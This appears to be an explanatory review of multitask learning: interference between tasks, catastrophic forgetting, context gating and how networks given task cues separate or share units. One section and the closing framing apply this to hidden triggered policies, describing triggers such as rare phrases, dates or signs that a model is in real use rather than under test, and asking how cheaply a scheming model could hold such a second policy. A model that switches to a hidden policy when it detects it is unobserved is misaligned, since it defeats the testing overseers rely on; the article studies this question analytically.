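# How one neural network holds several policies: context gating, task conditioning and hidden triggered behaviour

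## Interference between policies, and what a context signal changes

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network examples, computes an error score called the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A policy is a rule from inputs to outputs or actions, such as "put this sentence into French" or "steer this robot arm to the drawer". One network can hold several policies. For example, a translation model can cover fifteen languages, and a chat model can write legal prose for one customer and code for another. All the policies use the same weights, and the input determines which one the network follows.

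Sharing weights across tasks can improve performance on them, which researchers call synergy. For example, a model that learns French and Spanish together may do better at both than two separate models would. Sharing weights can also cause interference, or negative transfer, when training on one task makes the network worse at another. Most designs that reduce interference rely on a context signal, which is any input that identifies the current task or situation. These designs differ in how the signal enters the network and what it acts on.

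Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measure interference as a relative difference in loss on held-out text:

(single-task loss − multitask loss) / single-task loss

Negative values mean interference and positive values mean synergy. If a model trained only on English-to-Spanish translation reaches a loss of 2.0 and its multilingual counterpart reaches 2.2 on the same sentences, the score is −0.1. If the multilingual model reached 1.8 instead, the score would be +0.1.

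Their results on this measure depend heavily on model size. With 15 million English-Spanish sentence pairs making up a fifth of the training data, models of 11 and 44 million parameters (weights) suffered severe interference. The interference was gone at 176 million parameters, and there was clear synergy at about 705 million. Once Spanish had plenty of data, its similarity to the other languages hardly mattered. The small models lost performance even though every sentence carried a context signal, a token naming the target language, so something other than confusion about the task was hurting them.

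### Conflicting gradients and limited capacity

Each task has its own gradient, the direction in weight space along which that task's loss increases fastest. Joint training adds these gradients and moves the weights in the direction opposite to the sum. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small step against one task's gradient increases the other task's loss.

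Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the sum, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and hurt the weaker one more, than the gradients alone would suggest. Conflict alone does no lasting damage, because a small step against the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues' method, gradient surgery, removes from each task's gradient the component that opposes the other's. In reinforcement learning (training by reward) on many tasks, it raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

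Conflicts also become rarer as networks grow. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks and found that gradients conflicted less often as they enlarged the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They suggest that gradient surgery may be unnecessary past a certain scale.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They prove that, in a simplified model with a shared layer of fixed width, the best solution ranks features by how often their task appears multiplied by how much of the answer they account for, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A narrow layer therefore fills up with features of the common tasks. The narrow network learns something from a batch of rare-task examples, but updates for the common tasks erase the gain before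 the next such batch.

They tested this by withholding the rare task for a stretch of steps, 1,280 in one run, and then returning it in a batch large enough to keep total exposure the same. Narrow networks lost almost everything they had learned of the task between batches, while wide ones retained enough to build on. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with an artificial task, showed the same pattern. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text had an average cosine of 0.10 with the direction of the artificial task, compared with almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. The spread in the smaller model was nearly as large as the average, which fits random collisions better than steady opposition. The measurement covers only the neurons most involved in one task, so it is supporting evidence but does not establish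 a general law.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats the shared part of a network as a channel that carries at most C bits of information about the input. The information it provides about each task's answers, summed over all tasks, cannot exceed C plus the redundancy among those answers. Ten unrelated tasks that each need one bit therefore require ten bits, but if the tasks overlap by four bits, six may be enough. If C is too small, at least one task gets less information than it needs, whatever the training method. The theorem does not establish how close real networks are to this bound, but the translation results suggest that models of ordinary size were not close to it.

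Too much capacity could in principle also reduce transfer between tasks. In the linear regression problems of *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a shared module at least as wide as the number of tasks can store each task separately, and nothing transfers between them. Shaham and colleagues found the opposite in translation, where synergy kept growing up to their largest model. The linear result describes the best solution when the module can store each task separately, and large networks trained on language evidently do not learn such a solution.

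### Training together and training in sequence

All of this concerns joint training, in which examples of every task are mixed together. Sequential training, in which tasks come one after another, does much more damage. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes catastrophic forgetting as the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that they do not, even after a little training on the new data.

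Limited capacity does not explain why a network forgets task A while training on task B. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network can learn both tasks if the examples alternate. In joint training, any step that damages task A raises the loss on the next task A examples, and training repairs the damage. Once those examples stop, damage to task A no longer affects the loss.

The gap also appears in language models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and code. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, improved on the starting model by 7.4% on average when the four subjects were mixed, but left it 23.1% worse when applied in four stages. Most of that decline came from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%, while the other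 three subjects lost between 0.7 and 4.9 points. The later stages overwrote the earlier ones even though the tasks were distinguishable from the input, since a mathematics problem looks nothing like a logic puzzle.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, produced gains of 12.6% on mixed data and 24.9% in stages. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight changes. Those from reinforcement learning were more than a hundred times smaller than those from fine-tuning, and the changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, with cosines around 0.00001, compared with roughly 0.1 or more for fine-tuning. The study used one small model, so the finding may not carry over to much larger ones.

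Gating means switching parts of a network on or off according to the context signal. Most gating experiments train the network on tasks one after another, and most supply the context label. A network that has to guess the context faces an added difficulty. A large gain from gating in sequential training shows that gating prevented a lot of forgetting, but the same tasks might have interfered little if the network had learned them together.

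### When the missing thing is information

Some interference does not depend on size or on the order of training. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) used images that each contain two handwritten digits. One task was to name the top-left digit and the other was to name the bottom-right digit, so the tasks shared the same images and differed only in the correct answers. A network with a single output forgot the earlier task almost completely, even with two established methods against forgetting, one that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks and one that checks each update against stored examples. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem. Kessler and colleagues use the word interference only for incompatible tasks of this kind, which is narrower than the usual sense.

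Suppose x is a number with mean zero and variance one, and the correct output is y = x in context A and y = −x in context B, with the two contexts equally common. A linear model without a context label predicts wx for some weight w. Its expected squared error is (1 − w)² in context A and (1 + w)² in context B, which averages to 1 + w². The error is lowest at w = 0, where the model always outputs zero and has an error of 1. More data or a bigger network does not help, because for any given x the correct answer is x half the time and −x the other half, and the best single guess is their average.

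Gradient surgery doesn't help the unlabelled model either. For any w between −1 and 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so removing the conflicting component from each leaves nothing, and w stays at its starting value. The convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues allows for this outcome.

Adding a label c, equal to +1 in context A and −1 in context B, as an extra input makes the prediction wx + vc and the average error 1 + w² + v². The best choice is again zero for both weights, with an error of 1, because the label only shifts the line up or down and the two contexts need different slopes. Suppose instead that the label multiplies the weight, so that the prediction is ucx. The error is then (1 − u)², which reaches 0 at u = 1. This model has one adjustable number, as does the unlabelled model, whose error could not go below 1. It does better because the label carries information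 about the context and can change the slope.

The usual way to give a network a label is to append it to the input. *Fusion Strategies for Learning User Embeddings with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that appending a context vector e to an input x gives W₁x + W₂e at the next layer, so the context enters as an added term. In the terms of *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (2022), an appended context changes only the first layer's bias, the constant added before the nonlinearity.

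Nonlinear networks can overcome this limit on appended labels. Suppose two units each output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and x always lies between −K and K. One unit receives x + Kc and the other receives −x − Kc. In context A, the first unit outputs x + K and the second outputs zero. In context B, the first outputs zero and the second outputs K − x. Adding the two outputs and subtracting K gives x in context A and −x in context B. The appended label therefore acts as a gate by switching off one unit in each context. Other designs use a separate module to set the network's weights from the context. The robotics paper *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) compares these designs with networks that append the context to their input, and says they have less interference because they can define a different function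 for each context.

A network trained on one context after another can forget the first even if it receives a suitable context label. Suppose the target is x in context A and −x in context B, and the prediction is (w + uc)x, with c equal to 1 in A and 0 in B. Joint training can reach zero error in both contexts with w = −1 and u = 2. Training on A alone, starting from zero, raises both weights to ½. Training on B alone then lowers w to −1 but leaves u unchanged because c is 0. The slope in A is now −½, and the squared error there is 2.25x², compared with x² for always answering zero.

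*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) reports the same failure in a real network. The network received a picture of a tree and a signal for which of two tasks applied, one about how leafy the tree was and the other about how branchy. It learned both tasks when they were interleaved, but when they came in blocks it treated the leafiness task as if it were the branchiness task. Adding a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, gave the network trained in blocks internal representations much like those of the interleaved one.

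### A policy with a switch

The general case has the same form as the toy example. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a conditional policy for a language model that can act through software tools. Stripped to its core, it reads:

- output = policy 1 applied to the input, if T = 1
- output = policy 0 applied to the input, if T = 0

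T is a yes-or-no function of the system's input, such as the conversation, retrieved documents or stored memory. In the toy problem, T is 0 in context A and 1 in context B, and the slope is 1 − 2T. When T detects an input feature that switches a model to a second policy, that feature is a trigger. A trigger can be a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary words, a date, or a sign that the model is in real use and not under test.

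A trigger, then, has the same form as any other context signal, though no one gives the network a label for it. Some people argue that a scheming model, one that behaves well in training but has a different disposition for other occasions, performs worse because of that second disposition. The size of this loss depends on how easily one network can hold two policies, and the question is whether it can hold a hidden, triggered policy as easily as a second labelled task.

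## Random gating of units across hundreds of image tasks

The simplest version of gating picks at random which units each task may use. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, tested it on sequences of 100 and then 500 tasks, when the leading methods against catastrophic forgetting had been tested on about ten. The idea came from neuroscience. Switching between tasks appears to open up small, mostly separate sets of branches on the brain's neurons, so learning one task changes few of the connections that serve another.

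The main test was permuted MNIST, which is based on a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Each new task applies one random shuffle of the pixel positions to every image, and the network still has to name the digit. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units and ten outputs, which all the tasks shared. It reached 98.5% accuracy on any single shuffle. After training on ten shuffles in a row, its average accuracy over all ten was 52.5%. After a hundred it was 19.1%, where guessing would give 10%. Researchers have since used the same benchmark to test many other designs, including hypernetworks, which generate a separate set of weights for each task.

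### How the gate works

For each task, the method picks a new random 80% of the hidden units and multiplies their output by zero. The other 20%, about 400 units per layer, work as usual. The choice stays fixed for that task.

The gate protects earlier tasks because a silenced unit also stops learning. The gradient for a weight is the sending unit's activity multiplied by the error that comes back from the receiving unit. Silencing the sender makes its activity zero, and silencing the receiver makes the error zero because that unit's output no longer affects the loss. A weight between the two hidden layers therefore changes only when both of its units are on. Masse and colleagues also reset the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, at the start of each task. Otherwise, leftover momentum from the previous task could keep changing the weights of units that the new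 gate had just silenced.

The method needs the task label during both training and use. During training, the label selects the mask, which determines which units are updated. In use, the label must select the same mask, because what the network learned about shuffle 37 is stored in the units that were on during training on that shuffle. A wrong label would send the image through units trained on a different shuffle. The method cannot infer the label from the image, as Masse and colleagues point out.

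### How much two random masks overlap

With 20% of the units on, a weight between the two hidden layers is used for a given task only if the units at both ends are on, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The network has 4 million such weights, so each task uses about 160,000 of them. A second task with its own random mask reuses about 4% of those 160,000, or 6,400 weights. Weights from the input pixels are gated at only one end, so the second task reuses about 20% of the input weights that the first task used.

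These overlaps are small for two tasks and large for a hundred. Over 100 tasks, each weight between the hidden layers is used in four tasks on average, and each input weight in twenty. The chance that no later task uses a given hidden-layer weight from task 1 is 0.96⁹, or about 69%, after ten tasks and 0.96⁹⁹, or about 2%, after a hundred. Consistent with this, average accuracy with gating alone was 97.1% after ten tasks and 61.4% after a hundred.

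Gating more units delays the problem. At 80% gating, about 20 of 500 tasks would use each weight between the hidden layers. For their 500-task run, Masse and colleagues silenced eleven of every twelve units, which lowers the probability that a task uses a given weight to 1/144, or about 3.5 tasks per weight. This also leaves each task with a smaller network. Across all layers, a task uses about 8.5% of the weights at 80% gating and about 3% at eleven-twelfths.

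### Penalising changes to important weights

Since random masks always overlap somewhere, Masse and colleagues combined gating with synaptic stabilization, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = Lₖ + c Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᵖʳᵉᵛ)²

Lₖ is the ordinary loss on the new task k. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢᵖʳᵉᵛ is its value at the end of training on the previous task. Ωᵢ is the weight's importance to all earlier tasks, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose the new task's loss, as a function of one weight, is (θ − 1)², and the weight's old value is 0. The total is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + cΩ), so an unimportant weight, with Ω = 0, moves to 1, while a weight with cΩ = 9 moves only to 0.1.

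*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, one of the two methods that supply the importance scores. After each task, this method scores each weight by how strongly a small change in it would alter the network's predictions. Each score is an average of squared gradients, which is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

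Synaptic intelligence, a method from 2017, instead scores each weight during training. At every step it multiplies the change in the weight by the negative of the weight's gradient, which estimates how much the change lowered the loss. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) explains that these contributions add up over all weights to the total fall in loss. A weight's score is its total contribution divided by the square of the distance it moved, with a small constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero.

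In the version Masse and colleagues used, importance accumulates from task to task in both stabilization methods, so the weights become harder to change as the sequence gets longer. With stabilization alone, the weights moved less during each later task, and accuracy on each new task fell. Gating reduced this problem. Between the hidden layers, the average importance score after 100 tasks was 0.076 with synaptic intelligence alone and 0.026 with gating added. While the network learned the hundredth shuffle, those weights moved a total distance of 1.26 without gating and 8.54 with it, and most of the movement was in weights with low scores. Gating leaves little-used weights available for new tasks, and the penalty protects the weights that several tasks share.

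Silencing more units reduces the overlap between tasks but leaves fewer units to learn each one. Masse and colleagues tried silencing five different fractions between 50% and 87% on 100 tasks that each shuffled the image pixels differently, always with synaptic intelligence. Accuracy was highest, at about 95.5%, when 80% to 87% of units were silenced. They expect the best fraction to vary with the size of the network and the number of tasks.

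### What gating added, and what the label alone added

In permuted MNIST, each output unit stands for the same digit in every task, which simplifies the problem. Masse and colleagues therefore ran a second test on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They split it into 100 tasks of ten classes each, with the same ten output units standing for different classes in each task. They trained the lower, convolutional layers on two other image collections and then froze them. Only the two hidden layers above had gates.

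The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after the network had learned all 100 tasks in sequence.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1 | 10.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.8 | 11.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 82.3 | 12.3 |
| Gating alone | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation + context input | 87.3 | 44.4 |
| Synaptic intelligence + context input | 89.6 | 42.7 |
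| Elastic weight consolidation + gating | 95.4 | 52.4 |
| Synaptic intelligence + gating | 95.4 | 50.7 |

A network that learned a single task reached 98.5% on MNIST, about three points more than the combined method. On ImageNet, a network that started afresh for each task averaged 56.5%, about four to six points more than the combined method. Over 500 shuffles, gating with synaptic intelligence still averaged 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for synaptic intelligence alone.

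The rows with a context input are the most important controls. These networks had no gates and received the task label as an extra input to both hidden layers, through trainable weights. On ImageNet, stabilized networks without the label scored little better than chance, because each output unit stood for a different class in every task. Adding the label raised their scores by more than 30 points, and replacing the context input with gates added another eight. On MNIST, networks with gates scored six to eight points higher than those with the context input.

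In another ImageNet control, each class had its own output unit, and the task label switched off the 990 units that did not belong to the current task. Elastic weight consolidation reached 54.9% accuracy in this setup without any gates in the hidden layers, slightly better than gating with shared outputs. On these images, then, the label was nearly as useful at the output as inside the network. The frozen convolutional layers may have contributed to this result, because they could not forget anything.

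A fixed partition performed worse than random masks on both benchmarks. Masse and colleagues split the network into five separate sub-networks with the same total number of weights and gave each one a fifth of the tasks, along with the context input. With synaptic intelligence, the partitioned network reached 93.1% on MNIST and 40.0% on ImageNet. Each task could use more than twice as many weights as under random gating, but it shared all of them with 19 other tasks.

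The recurrent networks give the clearest comparison between two ways of providing the same task label. Masse and colleagues trained networks of 256 memory cells, which carry information from one moment to the next, on 20 tasks from neuroscience experiments. In a typical task, the subject watches moving dots and responds with an eye movement. The correct movement is in the direction of the dots in the Go task and in the opposite direction in the Anti-Go task. A network needs a context signal to learn both, as with y = x and y = −x.

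With synaptic intelligence and the label as an extra input, accuracy averaged 80.0% and was 43.1% on the worst task. With synaptic intelligence and gating, it averaged 98.2% and was 92.9% on the worst task. A version that learned from reward averaged 96.4%. Masse and colleagues gave no figures here for gating alone or stabilization alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on combining them.

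Zenke and Laborieux conclude in their review that gating alone is not competitive with stabilization methods such as synaptic intelligence, but that the two work well together. Their evidence is a replot of Masse and colleagues' permuted MNIST results, not a new experiment. In those results, gating alone fell behind with 100 permutations but matched synaptic intelligence with ten (97.1% against 97.0%). On the ImageNet test, gating alone scored more than twice as high as either stabilization method, though only the gated network had the task label.

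### Gates that the network learns

Random masks take no account of how hard a task is or of which earlier units might help with it. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, trained the masks together with the weights. Each unit has one trainable number e for each task, and its gate is

a = σ(s·e)

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The factor s starts near zero, which leaves every gate half open, and climbs to 400 in the course of each pass through the data. By the end, almost every gate is either open or shut.

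A second rule protects what earlier tasks have learned. After each task, the method records the highest gate value that each unit has had in any task so far. It then multiplies the gradient of every weight by 1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ), where aᵢ and aⱼ are the recorded values of the two units the weight connects. If earlier tasks used both units, the weight can no longer change. The method also penalizes each task for opening new units but not for reusing old ones. A later task can therefore use an earlier task's weights without damaging them, which random masks allow only by chance.

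Serrà and colleagues tested this on eight image collections in random order. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means accuracy as good as training on all the tasks together and −1 means accuracy no better than guessing. After eight tasks, their method scored −0.06, elastic weight consolidation scored −0.25 and ordinary training scored −0.66. Their method therefore lost little accuracy by learning the tasks one at a time, at least in a network of 7 million weights with eight tasks.

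Masse and colleagues tested the learned masks on 100 shuffles of MNIST and measured 93.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for random gating with synaptic intelligence after equally long training. They describe the learned masks as gating without stabilization, but the method freezes weights, which is a strict form of stabilization. That strictness may explain the lower accuracy, because a frozen weight can never change again, whereas a penalty lets an important weight move a little when that would greatly help with a new task.

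Barry, Gerstner and Bellec (2023), in *Context selectivity with dynamic availability enables lifelong continual learning*, built a method called GateON around this problem. Its gates are also trainable, but they can settle anywhere between open and shut. Each weight has an availability A between 0 and 1, which multiplies its updates. The method estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed, using the square of the weight times its gradient, and scales this relevance μ so that the average over a layer is 1. At each step it updates

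A ← A × (1 − η(μ − ε))

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here η sets the speed. When μ is greater than ε, the weight freezes gradually, and when μ is smaller, it thaws. With ε = 0, weights can only freeze.

Barry and colleagues tested learned gates and freezing separately and together on 100 shuffles. Learned gates alone kept 55.1% accuracy, freezing alone kept 18.7%, and the two together kept 96.5%, compared with 26.3% for ordinary training. Unlike the review's verdict, this test is independent, and it also shows that gates alone fail over long sequences. Barry and colleagues write that each method improves substantially on ordinary training, but in their own results freezing alone did worse on all three 100-task benchmarks.

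Thawing also improved accuracy. In the variant with one availability value per unit, accuracy over the 100 shuffles was 95.7% with thawing (ε = 1) and 73.6% when weights could only freeze. Without thawing, the network ran out of free units after 10 to 20 tasks and could learn little after that.

*AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in the learned masks of Serrà and colleagues. In a small network, with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units, the masks had taken up nearly all the capacity by about the eighth shuffle. Average accuracy over 20 shuffles was 67.6%. The network lost almost nothing on the tasks it had learned, but it scored about 30 points below a fresh network on new ones. The AdaHAT method lets frozen weights change by tiny amounts, which are smaller for weights that many earlier tasks use and larger when free capacity runs low. This raised the average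 to 79.9%. The network then scored within 2.5 points of a fresh network on new tasks, but lost about 15 points on old ones. Wang and colleagues set the penalty on opening new units near the bottom of the range that Serrà and colleagues recommend, because they wanted to study a full network. A stronger penalty would probably have filled it more slowly.

### Limits of the evidence

The experimenter gave all of these networks the task label. One variant of GateON detects a change of task from a sudden rise in the loss, but computing the loss requires the correct answers, so this does not help a network in ordinary use. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) applies the masks of Serrà and colleagues to a harder setting, in which the system has to choose among the classes of all its tasks. The masks protect the weights, and a separate mechanism has to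 identify the task.

Permuted MNIST also makes it easy to keep tasks apart. Serrà and colleagues note that many pixels in MNIST are close to zero, which makes the important weights easy to identify and freeze without touching the weights that matter for other shuffles. They reported 98.6% accuracy on ten shuffles. Barry and colleagues could not reproduce that figure, which is higher than the 98.0% they measured for networks that each learned one shuffle.

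Shuffling also destroys most of what the tasks could have shared. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably does not let one task help another. Barry and colleagues found that learned gates let one task help another somewhat when the tasks had more in common. Their networks gained up to 0.7 points on rotated digits over networks that learned each task alone, but gained nothing on shuffled pixels. The gain was 3.5 points when they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to judge the sentiment of reviews for one product after another.

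A simple task loses little accuracy when it gets only a small part of the network. Serrà and colleagues compressed their network to 1% of its size for MNIST, but CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, needed 21%. A hundred tasks that each need a fifth of the network cannot all have separate weights, and a gate that leaves such a task 8.5% of the network would lower its accuracy even without interference from other tasks.

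Holding two policies is much easier than holding a hundred. If random gates silenced 80% of the units for each task, a second task would reuse about 4% of the first task's weights between the hidden layers, and at that level gating alone prevents most of the damage to the first task. This applies to a hidden policy only if the network can separate the units each policy uses. Here the experimenters either imposed the gates or built in a mechanism for learning them, so neither result shows whether a network given only a task cue would develop such gates through ordinary training.

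## Recurrent networks given a task cue: separate or shared units

Masse and colleagues chose which units each task could use, and Serrà and colleagues built a trainable gate into every unit. Most networks instead receive a task cue as an extra input, and ordinary training adjusts the weights on that input. Such a network could still develop separate units for each task or use the same units for all of them.

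### How an added cue becomes a gate

The first section showed that two units can turn an added cue into a gate when the right answer is x in one context and −x in the other. Such units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. For x between −1 and 1 and a cue c of 1 or −1, one version is:

y = ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(x − c) − c

P is the first unit and Q is the second. The cue silences Q when c = 1, which gives y = x, and it silences P when c = −1, which gives y = −x.

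The cue has to be strong enough to do this. If a factor k multiplies c in all three places, the output stays between −k and k. With k = 0.5, c = 1 and x = 0.8, both units are on and y = 1.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the correct output is 0.8.

A silenced unit also stops learning, as in random gating. Training with c = −1 leaves every weight into and out of P unchanged, and only the weight on the final −c is used in both contexts. A network that already had these weights could learn one context after the other with little forgetting, but it is less clear that ordinary training would produce them.

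### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this by training a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. The units feed back into one another, so the network's activity depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. Some tasks were versions of the Go and Anti-Go tasks described earlier. Others required judging which of two stimuli was stronger, or comparing a stimulus with one held in memory. Each task had its own rule input, which was on throughout every trial of that task. The researchers mixed the tasks at random during training and did not assign units to tasks.

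Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task. The units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of the tasks. The clusters corresponded more to computations than to individual tasks. One was used in the whole family of tasks with opposite responses, and another in both the comparisons from memory and the simpler judgements of strength. Setting a cluster's output to zero lowered performance on the tasks that needed its computation and left performance on the others about the same.

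Two of the tasks show the gate directly. Each trial presented two stimulus features, and the rule determined which one the network had to judge. One group of units handled the first feature and another handled the second. The rule input for each task had strong negative weights onto the group that handled the irrelevant feature, which silenced it. P and Q have the same arrangement, but here training produced it. Both groups fed a third group, which made the decision in either task. Removing the group for one feature made the network fail only the task that needed that feature, while removing the third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

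Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the number of clusters depended most on the units' activation function. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU) formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks whose units level off at high input, such as tanh units, formed only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed. All the networks compared had learned the tasks, so a network can hold many policies without giving each computation its own units.

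### Computations that several tasks reuse

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied how their activity changed over time. They searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input is constant. For example, a ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity stays wherever on the ring the stimulus put it. They call a reusable piece of dynamics like this a dynamical motif.

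To test whether two tasks share a motif, they changed the rule input in small steps from one task's value to the other's and followed the fixed points. If the fixed points move smoothly, both tasks use the same structure. A sudden jump suggests that the tasks do not, but this is weaker evidence, because the fixed points might have moved smoothly along another path between the two rule inputs.

Two memory tasks had identical stimuli but required opposite responses. The network handled this conflict while the stimulus was on, when activity moved towards a different fixed point in each task. It then used the same ring in both tasks to remember the direction of the response.

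Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise, so limited capacity does not explain the sharing. In the linear regression problems described earlier, by contrast, a wide enough shared module can store each task separately. Some tasks did have their own motifs, including a task that required an immediate response opposite to the stimulus.

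Reuse also let the network learn a new task by training few weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except the memory task with the opposite response, froze it, and then trained only the weights from a new rule input, one for each recurrent unit. The network learned the missing task, and the old tasks were unaffected because none of their weights changed. Earlier training on just two tasks worked nearly as well if one taught the network to reverse a direction and the other taught it to remember a direction. Without the reversal task, learning was slow and unreliable. If a network already has the abilities a second policy requires, adding that policy may therefore take few weights beyond those that carry its cue.

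### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that clusters of units correspond to computations and that several tasks can use the same cluster. Driscoll and colleagues also repeated the removal experiments and explained the results by showing that removing a cluster moved or destroyed the fixed points of one motif. Tasks that did not use that motif were mostly unaffected.

Yang and colleagues found few clusters of units in tanh networks, whereas Driscoll and colleagues found the same groupings of tasks there as in other networks, but spread across all the units. A motif can occupy its own directions in the space of activity, called a subspace, even if no single unit belongs to it alone. If one task varies the sum of two units' activities and another varies their difference, both units take part in both tasks, but the two signals do not mix. Driscoll and colleagues argue that motifs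 line up with individual units when activity cannot go below zero and training penalises high activity. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also found few clusters in networks with a version of tanh that never goes below zero.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested the subspace claim by deleting parts of the activity. They trained networks on 11 of the tasks and compared two that have no computation in common, reversing a direction and judging which stimulus is stronger. The index they used is higher when deleting one part of the activity harms only one task and deleting another part harms only the other.

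| Parts deleted | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

These results support Driscoll and colleagues, since the tanh network had separate parts for the two tasks. But its parts were less separate than the softplus network's at every level, so the disagreement does not come only from examining different levels.

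### Rich and lazy learning

The size of the initial weights also affects whether units separate. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units and no recurrence on two tasks, mixed together. The network received a picture of a blob and a context cue, and had to report the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

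Large initial weights led to lazy learning, in which the weights into the hidden units barely changed and training mostly adjusted the weights from those units to the output. Small initial weights led to rich learning, in which the hidden units adapted to the tasks. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were less affected by noise in the input.

In the rich networks, up to about 60% of hidden units responded in only one of the two contexts. The weights from the two cues to these units tended to have opposite signs, as they do for P and Q. The units for each context mainly encoded the position that mattered in that context, and the two positions varied along perpendicular directions in the space of activity, hence "orthogonal" in the title. Removing the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy, but removing those specific to one context reduced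 it to about 70%. Removing the units for one task reduced accuracy only on that task.

In the lazy networks, it made little difference which kind of unit Flesch and colleagues removed. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), a review of models of this type of task, explains that the hidden units in a lazy network keep their random responses to the stimuli, so their activity has no modular structure. A network can therefore resolve a conflict between tasks with either separate units or a large enough random mixture. A penalty on large weights, which is common in ordinary training, pushed networks that began with large weights towards using separate units.

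Flesch and colleagues also found the perpendicular arrangement in brain scans of people doing a version of the task with pictures of trees, and in existing recordings from one of two monkeys that judged colour or motion. They later published a correction because they had swapped the labels "colour" and "motion" in their figures of the monkey data. The mistake does not affect the network simulations.

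### Mixed training and blocks

The networks of Yang and colleagues and of Flesch and colleagues formed separate units when training mixed the tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* compares mixed training with training in blocks, using the same kind of blob pictures and small initial weights. About 20% of the network's hidden units were selective for the relevant position in just one task after mixed training, but none were after blocked training, which made the network forget the first task.

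The cue never changes within a block, so the network can learn each task without using it. Training therefore does not push the weights from the two cues in opposite directions, and the second task overwrites the first. The researchers tested this by setting the gates by hand. They gave each hidden unit a positive weight from one cue and a negative weight from the other, then trained the rest of the network in blocks. The network no longer forgot the first task, which shows that it already had enough units for both tasks but lacked the gates.

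The Hebbian rule mentioned earlier can produce these gates without an experimenter setting them. It moves a unit's incoming weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Here that is the difference between the two cues, so the two cue weights drift to opposite signs. A cue that accounted for little of the variation in the inputs would not have this effect. The method needed careful tuning, and the network forgot more as the blocks got longer, although it still did better than ordinary training when the blocks were twice their original length.

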